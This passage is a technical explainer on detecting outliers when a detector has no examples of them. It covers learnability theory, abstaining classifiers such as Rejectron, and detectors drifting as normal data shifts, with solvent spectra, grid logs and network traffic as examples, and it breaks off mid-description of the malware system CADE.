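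*Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) found that, on simulated industrial data, methods trained without labels were the best choice until at least 20–50 examples of faults were available. The solvent device had about 50 outlier spectra in each training set under the stated split, which by that rule was enough for a two-class method. It still accepted most of the new chemicals because all its training outliers were solvents.

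One-sided methods also differ in the kinds of outlier they detect best. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026) reports that no unsupervised method was statistically better than the rest in ADBench, a comparison of 30 algorithms on 57 datasets. A nearest-neighbour method was best at finding points far from all the data, while a method that compares local densities was best at finding points that are unusual only compared with their neighbours. Sugar spectra are probably far from all the solvent spectra, which suits a nearest-neighbour rule.

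### Designing a fairer test

Testing each held-out kind of outlier separately avoids having to infer its error rate from a mixed one. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes such a procedure for network attacks, in which the test set contains only normal traffic and the held-out type of attack.

A tester can also control how far the held-out outliers lie from the familiar ones. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses two procedures. The first treats one class of anomaly as known and the rest as unknown, and the second chooses the unknown anomalies by their distance in the feature space. Distance matters because two kinds of outlier with different names may look almost the same to a detector, as the two kinds of denial-of-service attack did.

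Testers could use the existing solvent spectra to build a harder test than Glavin and Madden's. They could remove from training every non-chlorinated spectrum that contains toluene, use those spectra as the unexpected outliers, and then repeat this for acetone and each of the other non-chlorinated solvents. This would be harder because the outliers would be solvents and their mixtures, which one-sided nearest neighbour and one-sided k-means accepted much more often than sugars and salts. Each test would be small, since there are only 76 non-chlorinated spectra.

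## Whether any method can reject outliers it has no examples of

Different detectors performed best in these experiments depending on which outliers the testers held out. Statistical theory explains why and shows which assumptions would let a detector reject outliers it has no examples of.

### The best possible test

Suppose someone knew exactly how targets and outliers are distributed. The best test would compare the two densities at an input x, and reject x when

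p(x | outlier) / p(x | target) > t

Raising the threshold t makes the detector reject fewer targets and accept more outliers. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test that rejects the same share of targets catches more outliers. Rejecting any region loses some targets and catches some outliers, so a detector should first reject the regions that catch the most outliers per target lost.

For example, suppose a detector may reject at most 5% of targets, and its inputs fall into four regions of equal size:

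| Region | Share of targets | Share of outliers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 60% | 12 |
| B | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |
| C | 2% | 5% | 2.5 |
| D | 90% | 30% | 0.3 |

The best test rejects region A and catches 60% of outliers. A one-sided method does not have the outlier column. If it rejects the regions where targets are rarest, it rejects B and C and catches only 10% of outliers. That would have been the right choice if outliers were equally common in all four regions, because B and C would then contain half of them and A only a quarter.

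If p(x | outlier) is a constant k, the best test rejects x when p(x | target) is below k/t. One-sided density methods apply this same test, so using one amounts to assuming that outliers are spread evenly over the feature space. Open-space risk, which measures the volume that a detector accepts, depends on a similar assumption.

A two-class method instead estimates the ratio from its training outliers. In a region with neither targets nor outliers in the training data, such as the one around sucrose, this estimate is zero divided by zero, and the label depends on the shape of the classifier's boundary.

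### How the choice of features changes the answer

Whether outliers are evenly spread depends on how one measures them. Suppose a machine inspects steel balls, and x is a ball's diameter as a fraction of the largest possible. Targets have density 2x between 0 and 1, so larger balls are more common. A one-sided method keeps the densest 90% of targets. The share of targets below x is x², so the method rejects balls with x below √0.1 ≈ 0.316.

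Now suppose the machine weighs the balls instead. Weight is proportional to the cube of the diameter, so the new feature is y = x³. The share of targets below y is y^(2/3), and their density is (2/3)y^(−1/3), which falls as y rises. Cubing squeezes a wide range of small diameters into a narrow range of weights, so the lightest balls are now in the densest region. The same method now rejects balls with y above 0.9^(3/2) = 0.854, which are those with x above 0.949.

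Both versions reject 10% of the targets, but one rejects the smallest balls and the other the largest. The share of outliers that each catches depends on how the outliers are spread:

| Outliers | Method using diameter | Method using weight |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over diameters | 31.6% | 5.1% |
| Spread evenly over weights | 3.2% | 14.6% |

Rejecting 10% of balls at random would catch 10% of outliers, so each version does worse than chance when the other version's assumption holds.

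The best possible test does not have this problem, because changing from x to y multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. If outliers are spread evenly over diameters, the ratio for a given ball is 1/(2x) whichever feature the machine records.

A one-sided method's robustness therefore depends on the features its designer chose. With good features, future outliers fall in regions of the feature space where targets are rare, but the designer cannot tell from target examples alone whether they will.

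### Why no method works for every kind of outlier

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) investigated in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* whether enough target examples could make up for having no outlier examples. They allow several target classes, but their problem is the same as the one discussed here when there is only one.

Their definition of learnability considers a set of possible situations. Each situation has a target distribution, an outlier distribution and an unknown share α of outliers among the inputs. The learner receives a sample S of n targets and picks a rule from a set H. The risk R(h) of a rule h is its average loss, which in the simplest case is its error rate. Detection is learnable if some learner A has a bound ε(n) that shrinks to zero as n grows and holds in every situation:

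E[R(A(S)) − min R(h)] ≤ ε(n)

The minimum is over all rules in H, and E is the average over possible samples. The learner has to approach the best rule in H whatever the outliers are, but it does not have to be perfect.

The risk has two parts, the false rejection rate and the false acceptance rate:

R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_target(h) + α R_outlier(h)

Fang and colleagues prove that, when α can take any value from 0 up to but not including 1, learning is possible only if

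min R_α(h) = (1 − α) min R_target(h) + α min R_outlier(h)

Each minimum on the right may come from a different rule, while a single rule on the left has to handle both targets and outliers. The condition therefore requires that using one rule for both adds no risk. It is necessary because the training sample contains only targets, so the learner's choice cannot depend on α. The learner's average risk is then linear in α, and it can approach the minimum for every α only if the minimum is also linear in α.

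The condition fails when targets and outliers overlap. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every target and every outlier gives the same spectrum. The right side is then zero, because one rule can accept the spectrum and make no mistakes on targets, while another can reject it and make none on outliers. But a single rule must do one or the other, so the left side is the smaller of α and 1 − α. The detector should accept the spectrum if α is 0.3 and reject it if α is 0.7, but we cannot tell which is the case from any number of target examples. Fang and colleagues use this construction to prove that no learner can succeed in every situation, except in the trivial case where all the rules in H accept the same inputs.

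A detector that only scores inputs, without setting a threshold, has the same problem. Suppose targets give two spectra equally often, and the outliers all give one of the two, but nobody knows which. The detector's area under the ROC curve is 0.75 if it ranks the outliers' spectrum as more suspicious and 0.25 if it ranks the other one higher, so no ranking can guarantee 0.75 for both possible outlier spectra.

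Even without overlap, the rules in H may be too limited to separate targets from outliers. Suppose a rule can accept only an interval of numbers, targets fall equally often on 1 and 3, and outliers always fall on 2. Any interval that contains 1 and 3 also contains 2, so no rule can accept every target and reject every outlier. If half the inputs are outliers, the best interval accepts only one of the two target values and has an error rate of 25%.

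Fang and colleagues extend this to any H that has a finite VC dimension, can reject any given input, and has no limit on how many inputs its rules can accept. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way, which is 2 for intervals. A finite VC dimension is normally enough for two-class learning to work, but it is not enough here.

These theorems are about the worst case. When a few faint spectra overlap, a detector is not guaranteed to come close to the best rule, but it may still be useful.

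### When target examples are enough

If targets and outliers never overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite, a learner can accept the target inputs it has seen and reject all others. With a thousand equally likely target inputs, only about 0.7% would still be unseen after 5,000 examples. Fang and colleagues show that, for fully connected neural networks, a finite number of inputs is both necessary and sufficient for learning to detect all non-overlapping outliers. This helps little with spectra, because the possible digital spectra, though finite in number, are far too many for any training set to cover, and two recordings of the same sample are seldom identical.

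Another of their positive results requires that some rule in H makes no mistakes, that H is not too complex, and that the feature space has finite size. It also requires an equal mix of targets and outliers to have a density between 1/b and b throughout that space. Where there are no targets, the outlier density must then lie between 2/b and 2b. This is a looser form of the even-spread assumption, because outliers can be up to b² times denser in one region without targets than in another, but they cannot all gather at one point.

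Detection can also be possible when outliers are far from the targets. Fang and colleagues report that a nearest-neighbour detector approaches the best rule if the feature space is bounded and every outlier is more than a fixed distance τ from every target. They leave open when nearby outliers can be detected.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability to see whether the negative results would still hold. Fang and colleagues require one sample size that is enough in every situation, which Garov and Chaudhuri call uniform learnability. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider non-uniform learnability, in which the learner may collect as many targets as it needs in each situation, provided that it eventually stops.

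Even then, a lack of overlap is not enough. Suppose targets are spread evenly between 0 and 1 except for a tiny gap, and every outlier falls on one number inside the gap. The learner sees only finitely many examples, so the gap can always be too narrow for it to detect. If a tenth of inputs are outliers and the gap could be anywhere, the learner's best choice is to accept the whole range, including every outlier. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no learner can keep its expected risk below α(1 − α), here 0.09, in every situation without overlap. Their proof allows the learner to use any rule, so more flexible rules would not solve the problem. It also disproves a conjecture from the 2022 version of Fang and colleagues' paper, that a finite VC dimension would be enough if some rule in H made no mistakes.

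Further assumptions give better results. Garov and Chaudhuri's general strategy is to accept an input only if no outlier distribution consistent with the sample could produce it. What this means in practice depends on the assumption:

- **Distant outliers.** If all outliers are more than τ away from every target, the learner can accept everything within τ of a training target. It never accepts an outlier, and its accepted region grows to cover the targets as examples arrive.
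- **Smooth densities.** If the outlier density cannot change abruptly and there is no overlap, few outliers can lie very close to a target, so small balls around the training targets are safe. If the target density is smooth instead, the learner can accept regions where targets are common enough. Smoothness rules out the example with the gap, because there all the outliers fall on one number.
- **A convex target region.** If every point on a line between two targets is also in the target region, the learner can accept the smallest convex shape that contains its sample. This works when targets have a density, but can fail when they lie mostly on the edge of the region. For example, if nearly all of them lie on a circle, a polygon drawn through any finite number of them misses almost all the rest.

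All three permit non-uniform learning. For distant outliers or smooth densities, the same sample size is enough in every situation if the learner also knows a limit on how widely the targets can spread.

The solvent device satisfies these assumptions only in part. Sucrose may be far from every chlorinated spectrum, but a mixture with a trace of chloroform has almost the same spectrum as the same mixture without it, so no fixed distance separates chlorinated mixtures from the others. Convexity is more plausible, because mixing two chlorinated samples gives another chlorinated sample with a spectrum roughly between theirs. But with only about a hundred chlorinated training spectra and many more measurements per spectrum, new chlorinated samples would rarely fall inside the convex shape formed by the training spectra. Assumptions about unseen outliers generally have to be based on knowledge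 of the application, because the target examples contain no evidence for them.

### What unlabelled inputs add

Once a detector is in use, its owner has another source of evidence, the unlabelled inputs that arrive. If the target distribution has not changed, these inputs have density

q(x) = (1 − α) p(x | target) + α p(x | outlier)

Dividing by the target density gives

q(x) / p(x | target) = (1 − α) + α × p(x | outlier) / p(x | target)

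The left side increases with the ratio in the best possible test, so ranking inputs by either gives the same order of suspicion, even if α is unknown. In the four-region example, if a tenth of inputs are outliers, region A is 2.1 times as common in use as among targets, whereas C is only 1.15 times as common. The owner can estimate both densities on the left from data, without assuming that outliers are evenly spread. Estimating densities is still difficult when each input has many measurements, and the detector can't use the inputs until they arrive.

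Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, found a guarantee that avoids estimating densities. Their learner receives n labelled examples from a training distribution P, which can include both classes, and n unlabelled examples from a distribution Q, which can be anything at all. It produces a classifier that may abstain on some inputs. The true labelling rule must be the same under P and Q, and must belong to a known class C with VC dimension d. With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier then satisfies

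errors on Q ≤ 2ε\* and abstentions on P ≤ ε\*, where ε\* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

An error here is an input that the classifier labels wrongly instead of abstaining. The formula limits abstentions on inputs from the training distribution P, but not directly on inputs from Q. If Q consists entirely of unfamiliar inputs, the classifier may have to abstain on all of them. Its abstention rate on Q is at most its rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If a tenth of the inputs in use are of new kinds and the rest follow P, this distance is 0.1.

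### Why abstention and unlabelled inputs are both needed

A classifier that cannot abstain has to guess on inputs unlike its training data. If every training example were the same spectrum of toluene, the labels would give no information about sucrose, and the classifier could mislabel every sucrose spectrum.

Almost every classifier makes some mistakes, and without unlabelled inputs the learner cannot determine which of them will matter. A mistake that affects one in 10,000 inputs like the training data does little harm until an adversary finds it and sends the same input repeatedly. Each copy looks normal on its own, but the learner can detect from a batch of unlabelled inputs that this input is unusually common.

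Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that labels numbers as positive inside some unknown interval and negative outside it. Suppose all 1,000 training examples are negative, as in one-sided learning. The positive interval must lie in a gap between neighbouring training examples, or beyond the last one at either end. The learner can abstain in gaps that contain more than, say, 10 unlabelled inputs and label everything else negative. It makes at most 10 errors, because the interval lies in a single gap. Without the unlabelled inputs, it would have no basis for choosing which gaps to abstain in, and abstaining in all of them would mean abstaining almost everywhere.

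Their algorithm, Rejectron, applies the same idea to any class of rules:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Among the rules in C that agree with h on every training example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most unlabelled inputs not yet set aside.
3. If it disagrees on more than a share ε of all the unlabelled inputs, abstain wherever the two rules disagree, and return to step 2.
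4. Otherwise stop.

The true rule is in C and agrees with h on the training data. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the unlabelled inputs, the search would find the true rule or one that disagreed with h even more, so the algorithm would continue. Each round sets aside more than a fraction ε of the inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never abstains on a training example, so it rarely abstains on new inputs from the same distribution.

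In the earlier example with two measurements, h accepts anything whose first measurement exceeds 5, including the outlier at (12, 40). A tilted boundary can classify the training examples just as well and still reject that outlier. If enough of the unlabelled inputs lie near (12, 40), Rejectron will find such a boundary and abstain there.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on eight handwritten letters. They trained on lower-case letters, which also made up half of each test set. The other half was either capital letters or thousands of near-copies of a few images that the classifier had got wrong. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain without using test data, had an error rate of 0.8% in the test with capitals but 76.8% in the one with near-copies. A simplified version of Goldwasser and colleagues' method abstained on images that a second classifier could tell apart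 from the training data. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors in both tests and seldom abstained on lower-case letters from the familiar half.

### How strong the guarantees are

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, improved the bound by giving each abstention a fixed cost c, where an error costs 1. Their method considers every rule that fits the training labels and chooses where to abstain so that the worst-case cost over these rules is as low as possible. This calculation uses only the training data and the unlabelled inputs. The expected average cost is at most

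c × (total variation distance) + 2d log₂(3n) / n

The benchmark is a learner that knows both distributions and can abstain where Q(x)/P(x) is large. Not knowing the distributions adds little to the loss.

The next table compares the bounds for d = 10 and δ = 0.05. The last column gives only the second term of Kalai and Kanade's bound; the full bound also includes the loss from abstaining on unfamiliar inputs.

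| Labelled examples, with as many unlabelled | Goldwasser and colleagues: abstentions on P | Goldwasser and colleagues: errors on Q | Kalai and Kanade: second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28.6% | 57.2% | 3.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.9% | 19.9% | 0.36% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4% | 6.8% | 0.04% |

For the solvent device's 154 training spectra, both bounds exceed 100% and so guarantee nothing. Performance may be much better than these worst-case bounds, but Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some classes of rules, no learner can reduce its combined rate of errors and abstentions faster than √(d/n). Kalai and Kanade avoid this limit because they minimise the total loss on Q instead of separately limiting abstentions on P.

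Rare outliers can still go undetected, because the bounds limit only the overall error rate. If one sample in 500 is sucrose, the device could mislabel every sucrose spectrum and stay well within the 6.8% error that Goldwasser and colleagues' bound allows even with a million labelled examples. The guarantee is more useful against new outliers that arrive in large numbers, or against an adversary who repeats a successful trick.

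Rejectron can also be too slow to use, because it has to find the best rule in C repeatedly, and this can take impractically long even for flat boundaries. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gives faster algorithms for flat boundaries, decision trees and some other rules by assuming that the training inputs follow a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian. The method looks for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the unlabelled inputs than on the training distribution. Where the polynomial is very large, almost all the inputs are unlike the training data, so the method removes them.

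They also studied classifiers that can reject an entire batch when its distribution has shifted. Earlier algorithms of this type could reject a batch because of a tiny shift, but theirs tolerate a moderate one. These are advances in theory, but Raman spectra are unlikely to follow a Gaussian distribution, so the guarantees may not hold for the solvent device.

### What has to stay fixed

Kalai and Kanade, like Goldwasser and colleagues, assume that one labelling rule applies to both the training data and the inputs in use. Sucrose and an unfamiliar chlorinated solvent both fit this assumption, since P and Q may differ in their targets as well as their outliers. Results that use only target examples are narrower, because they also require the targets in use to follow the training distribution.

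The assumption can fail even if the definition stays the same, because new outliers may give the same spectra as targets. No rule can then label every spectrum correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the case in which the best rule has an error rate of up to η on both the training data (P) and the inputs in use (Q). They show that no learner can guarantee rates below √(η/8) for both errors on Q and abstentions on P. If η is 2%, this limit is 5%.

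Real concept drift breaks the assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a detector for illegal images, whose correct labels change when the law changes. In the earlier solvent example, suppose brominated solvents make up 5% of samples both in training and in use, and the new regulation then adds them to the targets. The distribution of inputs has not changed, so the total variation distance is zero. Nothing in the data would make Rejectron abstain on the brominated samples, because the old labels still appear to determine their class. The device confidently mislabels all of them, and more unlabelled spectra would not help.

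The bounds of Goel and colleagues include a quantity, λ, that reflects this. For each rule in the class, they add its error rate on the training data to its error rate in use, and λ is the smallest total. If one rule suits both periods, λ is small. In the brominated example, every rule is wrong about those samples either before or after the regulation, so λ is at least 5% and the guarantee is correspondingly weaker. An owner with only old labels and new spectra cannot calculate λ, so someone has to label new samples to discover that the rule has changed.

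## What happens when the target class itself changes

A one-sided detector depends on its designer having sampled the target class well and on the class not changing afterwards. The class of chlorinated solvents is largely stable, since pure chloroform will have the same spectrum in ten years. But many one-sided detectors learn from ordinary activity on computers and networks, which changes whenever people install software or alter their habits.

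In *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) call a detector trained only on normal data "immune" to changes in attacks, because it learned nothing from past attacks. They add that it degrades more when normal behaviour changes, which they call normality shift. Suppose a detector flags 1% of ordinary events. After a software update, a tenth of ordinary events take a form absent from its training data, and it flags all of them. Its false-alarm rate rises to 0.9 × 1% + 10% = 10.9%. A two-class detector might have raised fewer false alarms if the new events fell on the harmless side of its boundary.

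Normality shift is not always real drift. If an update makes a computer start its services in a different order, the new order is harmless and would have been harmless before the update. Han and colleagues write that a change in P(x) alone does not reduce performance, and that they focus on changes in P(y|x). The first claim seems wrong for a one-sided detector, because new kinds of harmless input can cause false alarms without any label changing. But their method tracks the detector's scores, so it does not depend on the distinction.

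### Updating a detector on a power grid

The method, OWAD, has four steps:

1. **Calibrate the scores.** It replaces each score with the share of known normal samples that score lower. If 60% of them score below 0.95, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.60. Raw scores often crowd together near 1, which hides differences between old and new data.
2. **Test for a shift.** It compares histograms of the old and new scores, then repeatedly shuffles the samples between the two groups to find how often chance alone produces so large a difference.
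3. **Choose samples to label.** It looks for a mixture of many old samples and few new ones that reproduces the new histogram. An analyst checks the chosen new samples and removes any attacks.
4. **Update the detector.** It trains on the remaining samples, with a penalty for changing parameters that still matter.

The last step minimises

L + λ Σ Ωᵢ (θᵢ\* − θᵢ)²

L is the ordinary training loss, θᵢ is a parameter's old value and θᵢ\* is its new value. Ωᵢ is large if the parameter matters for old samples that still represent normal behaviour. The detector can therefore forget old behaviour that is no longer normal and retain the rest.

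Han and colleagues tested this on 214 days of logs from a supercomputer. The detector, DeepLog, predicts the next log entry and flags entries that don't match its predictions. They updated it once, with labels for at most 30% of the new samples. Two test dates later, the updated detector raised 2,519 false alarms and missed 35 anomalies, compared with 6,585 and 39 for the original. Retraining on old and new samples together, with the same limit on labels, resulted in 6,213 false alarms.

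They also ran a trial with a company that operates part of China's power grid. For 18 weeks from October 2021 they collected logs from more than 20 devices, and they report the number of false alarms on three:

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, original detector | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No shift found |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

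On device B, the number of users and their use of a file-transfer service had changed dramatically. On device C, a system update around week 9 had changed the order in which services ran. For device A, the method selected about 200 logs, which an operator labelled and explained in half an hour.

The trial counted only false alarms, because nobody knew which attacks, if any, the detector had missed. A detector can always raise fewer alarms by accepting more of everything, including attacks. The supercomputer logs have labels for both classes, so that test is better evidence that the update did not just make the detector accept more of everything.

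### Ten years of network traffic

The grid trial lasted four months, whereas in *AnoShift*, Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) used network traffic that Kyoto University recorded from 2006 to 2015. Most of it came from honeypots, which are computers set up to attract attackers. They trained one-sided detectors on normal traffic from 2006–2010, then tested them on held-out traffic from the same years and on two later periods. For comparison, they trained two-class detectors, including XGBoost and a random forest, on both normal traffic and attacks. The figures are areas under the curve.

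| Detector | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.927 | 0.870 | 0.345 |
| Isolation forest | 0.861 | 0.753 | 0.272 |
| Autoencoder | 0.810 | 0.441 | 0.200 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.769 | 0.714 | 0.496 |
| XGBoost (two-class) | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.387 |
| Random forest (two-class) | 0.958 | 0.946 | 0.462 |

In 2014–2015, the best of the eleven detectors that learned without attack labels scored 0.504, which is no better than guessing. Most scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank attacks as more normal than normal traffic.

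This happened partly because normal traffic had moved far from the normal traffic of the training years, while attacks had moved closer to that earlier traffic. Dragoi and colleagues suggest that one cause was the growth of DNS traffic, the requests by which computers look up internet addresses, from 4% of the total in 2013 to 37% in 2014. One-sided detectors are therefore vulnerable to some changes in attacks. Although they do not depend on past attacks, they work only if future attacks are unlike past normal traffic. Training on past attacks helped the two-class detectors until 2013 but was not enough afterwards.

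Dragoi and colleagues then tried a training method that accounts for gradual change. Their network learns to predict hidden fields of a connection record from the other fields, and flags records it predicts badly as suspicious. They trained a new network for each successive year instead of one network on all five years together. Each new network learned from both that year's traffic and the previous network's predictions. This technique, called distillation, raised the average area under the curve over the five later years from 0.627 to 0.661.

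The gain was small in the worst year, 2014, when the detector's score rose only from 0.212 to 0.231. A network distilled from 2006 and 2007 alone scored 0.437 on that year, so adding three more years of old traffic lowered the score. None of these networks received data from the test years, so they could not learn what had changed. Han and colleagues, who did use later samples from the same Kyoto data, raised their detector's area under the curve by 0.09 for 2011 and 0.22 for 2013.

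Normal traffic may change less abruptly elsewhere than in the Kyoto data, where it came from a server that handled mail and DNS for a single domain. A change in that one machine's work could transform the whole class. The attack labels came largely from security software, which may have missed some attacks.

### Changes that a designer can foresee

Some changes in the target class are predictable. For example, a camera that inspects wood will eventually photograph sound wood under different lighting. In *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023) built a benchmark for such cases from four image datasets. Existing detectors often flagged normal images whose background or style had changed, and they missed some anomalies whose backgrounds resembled those in the training images.

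Their method needs no images from the new conditions. During training, it makes altered copies of each normal image and penalises the network if a copy's features differ from the original's. At test time, it moves each image's features towards those of a randomly chosen training image by sorting both sets of values and averaging those of equal rank. For example, with equal weighting, a test image with features (5, 2, 9) and a training image with values 1, 3 and 5 give (4, 1.5, 7). The features keep their order, but their range is closer to that of the training image.

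Cao and colleagues report that this improved the area under the curve by more than 10% over earlier methods on shifted images. But the designer has to know which changes are harmless. Cao's team left out alterations that slant or move the image, for example, because these could turn a normal image into an anomaly. The grid operator could not have listed the harmless changes for an update that nobody had written yet.

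### Learning the new normal without labels

When a designer cannot foresee the change, the detector can learn from the inputs it receives in use. This is called test-time adaptation, and it is attractive because it needs no labels. But those inputs include outliers, and a detector that learns from all of them may learn to accept the outliers too.

Suppose a detector accepts any measurement within 3 units of the normal average, which is 10. Normal activity then moves to 14, and attacks arrive at 17.5. The detector flags both. If it recalculates the average from all its new inputs, of which a fifth are attacks, it gets 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 17.5 = 14.7. It now accepts everything from 11.7 to 17.7, including the attacks. If it had used only the normal inputs, its upper limit would have been 17, and it would still have flagged the attacks.

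Huang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Normality Shifts*, call this anomaly contamination and propose a safeguard. Their detector is an autoencoder, so it scores inputs by how badly it reconstructs them. In use, it adapts as follows:

1. It scores the unlabelled inputs and selects those that it most confidently considers normal and those that it most confidently considers outliers. It sets the doubtful ones aside.
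2. It trains itself to reconstruct the first group better and the second group worse.
3. In its feature space, it pulls each presumed normal sample towards the three most similar known normal samples, and pushes presumed outliers away from theirs.
4. It adds the presumed normal samples to its store of known ones and repeats the process.

They tested it on 15 datasets of numerical records, most of them medical. To create a shift, they divided each dataset's normal samples into clusters, trained only on samples from the largest, and kept the other clusters for the test. This resembles a poor sample of the target class more than a change over time. The training data lack some kinds of target, rather than the kinds of outlier missing from an under-specified outlier class. The table gives areas under the curve for the full method and for versions with part of it removed.

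| Version | Average of 15 datasets | Thyroid disease |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.783 | 0.864 |
| Adaptation without step 3 | 0.643 | 0.419 |
| Adaptation that does not retain earlier normal patterns | 0.659 | 0.280 |
| Full method | 0.841 | 0.963 |

Careless adaptation gave worse results than no adaptation. On the thyroid data, it made a good detector perform worse than guessing. The full method had the highest average score of the 16 methods compared, and the next best scored 0.807.

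The safeguard reduces contamination but does not prevent it. On a dataset of fetal heart recordings, only 75% of the samples the detector presumed normal in the second round were normal, so it was learning to accept outliers. On handwritten digits, at most 7% of its presumed outliers were real outliers in the first four rounds, so it was learning to reject harmless samples. The detector's final scores on both datasets were still higher than without adaptation.

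A more basic limit is that the method relies on the original detector's most confident predictions. This works if new normal samples look more like the old ones than outliers do. In the Kyoto traffic of 2014–2015, attacks often looked more like the old normal samples than the new normal samples did, so such a method would probably select attacks as examples of the new normal. Han and colleagues ask an analyst to label samples because a detector trained only on normal data cannot distinguish a harmless new pattern from an attack.

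### New classes and shifting known classes together

Comparing unlabelled inputs with known targets can reveal a new kind of outlier, but the comparison becomes ambiguous if the known classes are also changing. Chaudhari and Saria (2025) study this case in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*. Their learner has labelled examples of the known classes and a later batch of unlabelled inputs, which may contain a new class.

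They assume that some rule available to the learner separates the new class from the known ones without error. They also assume that the known classes may change in frequency but do not produce inputs of a kind that was impossible in training. The solvent device would satisfy the second assumption if its laboratory switched from mostly chloroform to mostly dichloromethane, because its training data contain both. A chlorinated solvent missing from those data would violate it, and the method might mistake that solvent for a new class.

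Earlier work had shown that if only the proportions of the known classes change, it can be enough for each known class to have some inputs that no other class produces. Chaudhari and Saria prove that if the distribution within a class can change too, no algorithm can guarantee better than chance under this weaker condition, even if a perfect rule exists. An increase in one kind of input could then come from a known class or from a new one.

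A common approach trains a classifier to distinguish the old inputs from the new batch and treats whatever looks new as a new class. Suppose there are two known kinds of input, A and B, and a new kind, C:

| Kind | Share in training | Share in use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 80% |
| C | 0% | 10% |

The classifier will label B as new because B is eight times as common as before. Chaudhari and Saria's method, CoLOR, instead flags as few training inputs as possible while flagging at least a set share of the new batch. If that share is 10%, CoLOR can flag C without flagging any training inputs, whereas flagging an eighth of B would also flag 1.25% of the training inputs.

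The new class's share of the new inputs is unknown in advance, so CoLOR tries several shares at once. It keeps the version that flags the most new inputs while flagging less than 1% of held-out inputs from the training distribution. In the example, a share of 20% would require flagging all of C and an eighth of B. That would exceed the 1% limit, so CoLOR would choose 10%.

The main test used photographs of indoor scenes as the known classes and one kind of outdoor scene as the new class, which made up about 7% of the new batch on average. Chaudhari and Saria shifted the known classes by varying the proportions of subtypes within them. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve for finding the new class.

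| Method | Known classes unchanged | Known classes shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Old-versus-new classifier | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| CoLOR | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The old-versus-new classifier was perfect until the known classes shifted, so a test that changes only the outliers would not have revealed its weakness. CoLOR had a smaller advantage on another set of images, where its area under the ROC curve was 0.77, and on product reviews, where it was 0.79. The best competitors scored 0.76 on both. Rare new classes were harder to find, especially for the other methods.

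CoLOR's guarantee would probably not cover device C on the power grid. If the system update produced sequences of log entries that had never occurred before, those sequences would be new inputs from a known class, which the second assumption excludes.

### Which class is likelier to change

The target class is more likely to change when it consists of whatever people and machines ordinarily do. Device C's normal logs, for example, changed within weeks because someone updated the system, and the detector raised thousands of false alarms. Some normal classes are more stable. Device A showed no significant shift in 18 weeks, and Dragoi and colleagues found no clear shift over time in the system-log datasets they examined.

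When a stable property defines the target, as with the solvent device, the outliers are more likely to change than the target. The laboratory may start to handle new substances next year, but chlorinated molecules will stay the same.

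## When retraining repairs a detector

When the outliers change but the target does not, the obvious repair is to add the new outliers to the training data and retrain. Glavin and Madden conceded that this might work if someone finds the problem cases and labels them correctly. The new examples must also resemble future outliers, and the updated detector must be running before the harm is done.

### Errors that nobody sees

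Owners usually check only some of a detector's decisions. Security analysts, for example, investigate alarms but seldom look at events the detector accepted as ordinary. Suppose 100,000 events include 100 attacks of a known kind and 100 of a new kind. The detector catches 95% of the known kind and 5% of the new kind, and it raises false alarms on 1% of ordinary events.

| | Total | Raised an alarm (analysts check) | Accepted (nobody checks) |
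|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| New attack | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Ordinary event | 99,800 | 998 | 98,802 |

The detector misses half of all attacks, and the analysts' records contain only the 100 it caught. The new kind makes up 50% of all attacks but only 5% of those in the records. Retraining on these records would add 998 corrected false alarms and only five examples of the new attack to the training data, so the main effect may be fewer alarms. If the detector had caught none of the new attacks, the records would contain no examples of them.

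The solvent device could make a similar mistake for years. Samples that it accepts as chlorinated go to the stricter waste stream, and the laboratory has little reason to test them again, so the laboratory would keep paying to treat sugar as hazardous waste.

Checking a random sample of accepted events would reveal missed attacks, but only about one accepted event in 989 is an attack. Analysts would have to check about 3,000 events for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and about 20,000 to collect 20 examples for retraining.

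### Choosing which inputs to label

Analysts can find new outliers with fewer checks if they start with the inputs least like the training data. *CADE*, by Yang, Guo and colleagues, describes a system that does this for malware, which comes in families of related programs. The paper distinguishes between samples from an unseen family and samples from a known family that has changed, but like many security papers, it calls both concept drift.

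CADE looks for samples that fit none of the known families:

1. A neural network compresses each sample into a few numbers. Its training pulls samples of the same family together and pushes different families apart.
2. For each family, the system finds the centre and the median distance of the family's members from it.
3. It takes the difference between a new sample's distance and that median, and divides it by the family's typical deviation from the median.
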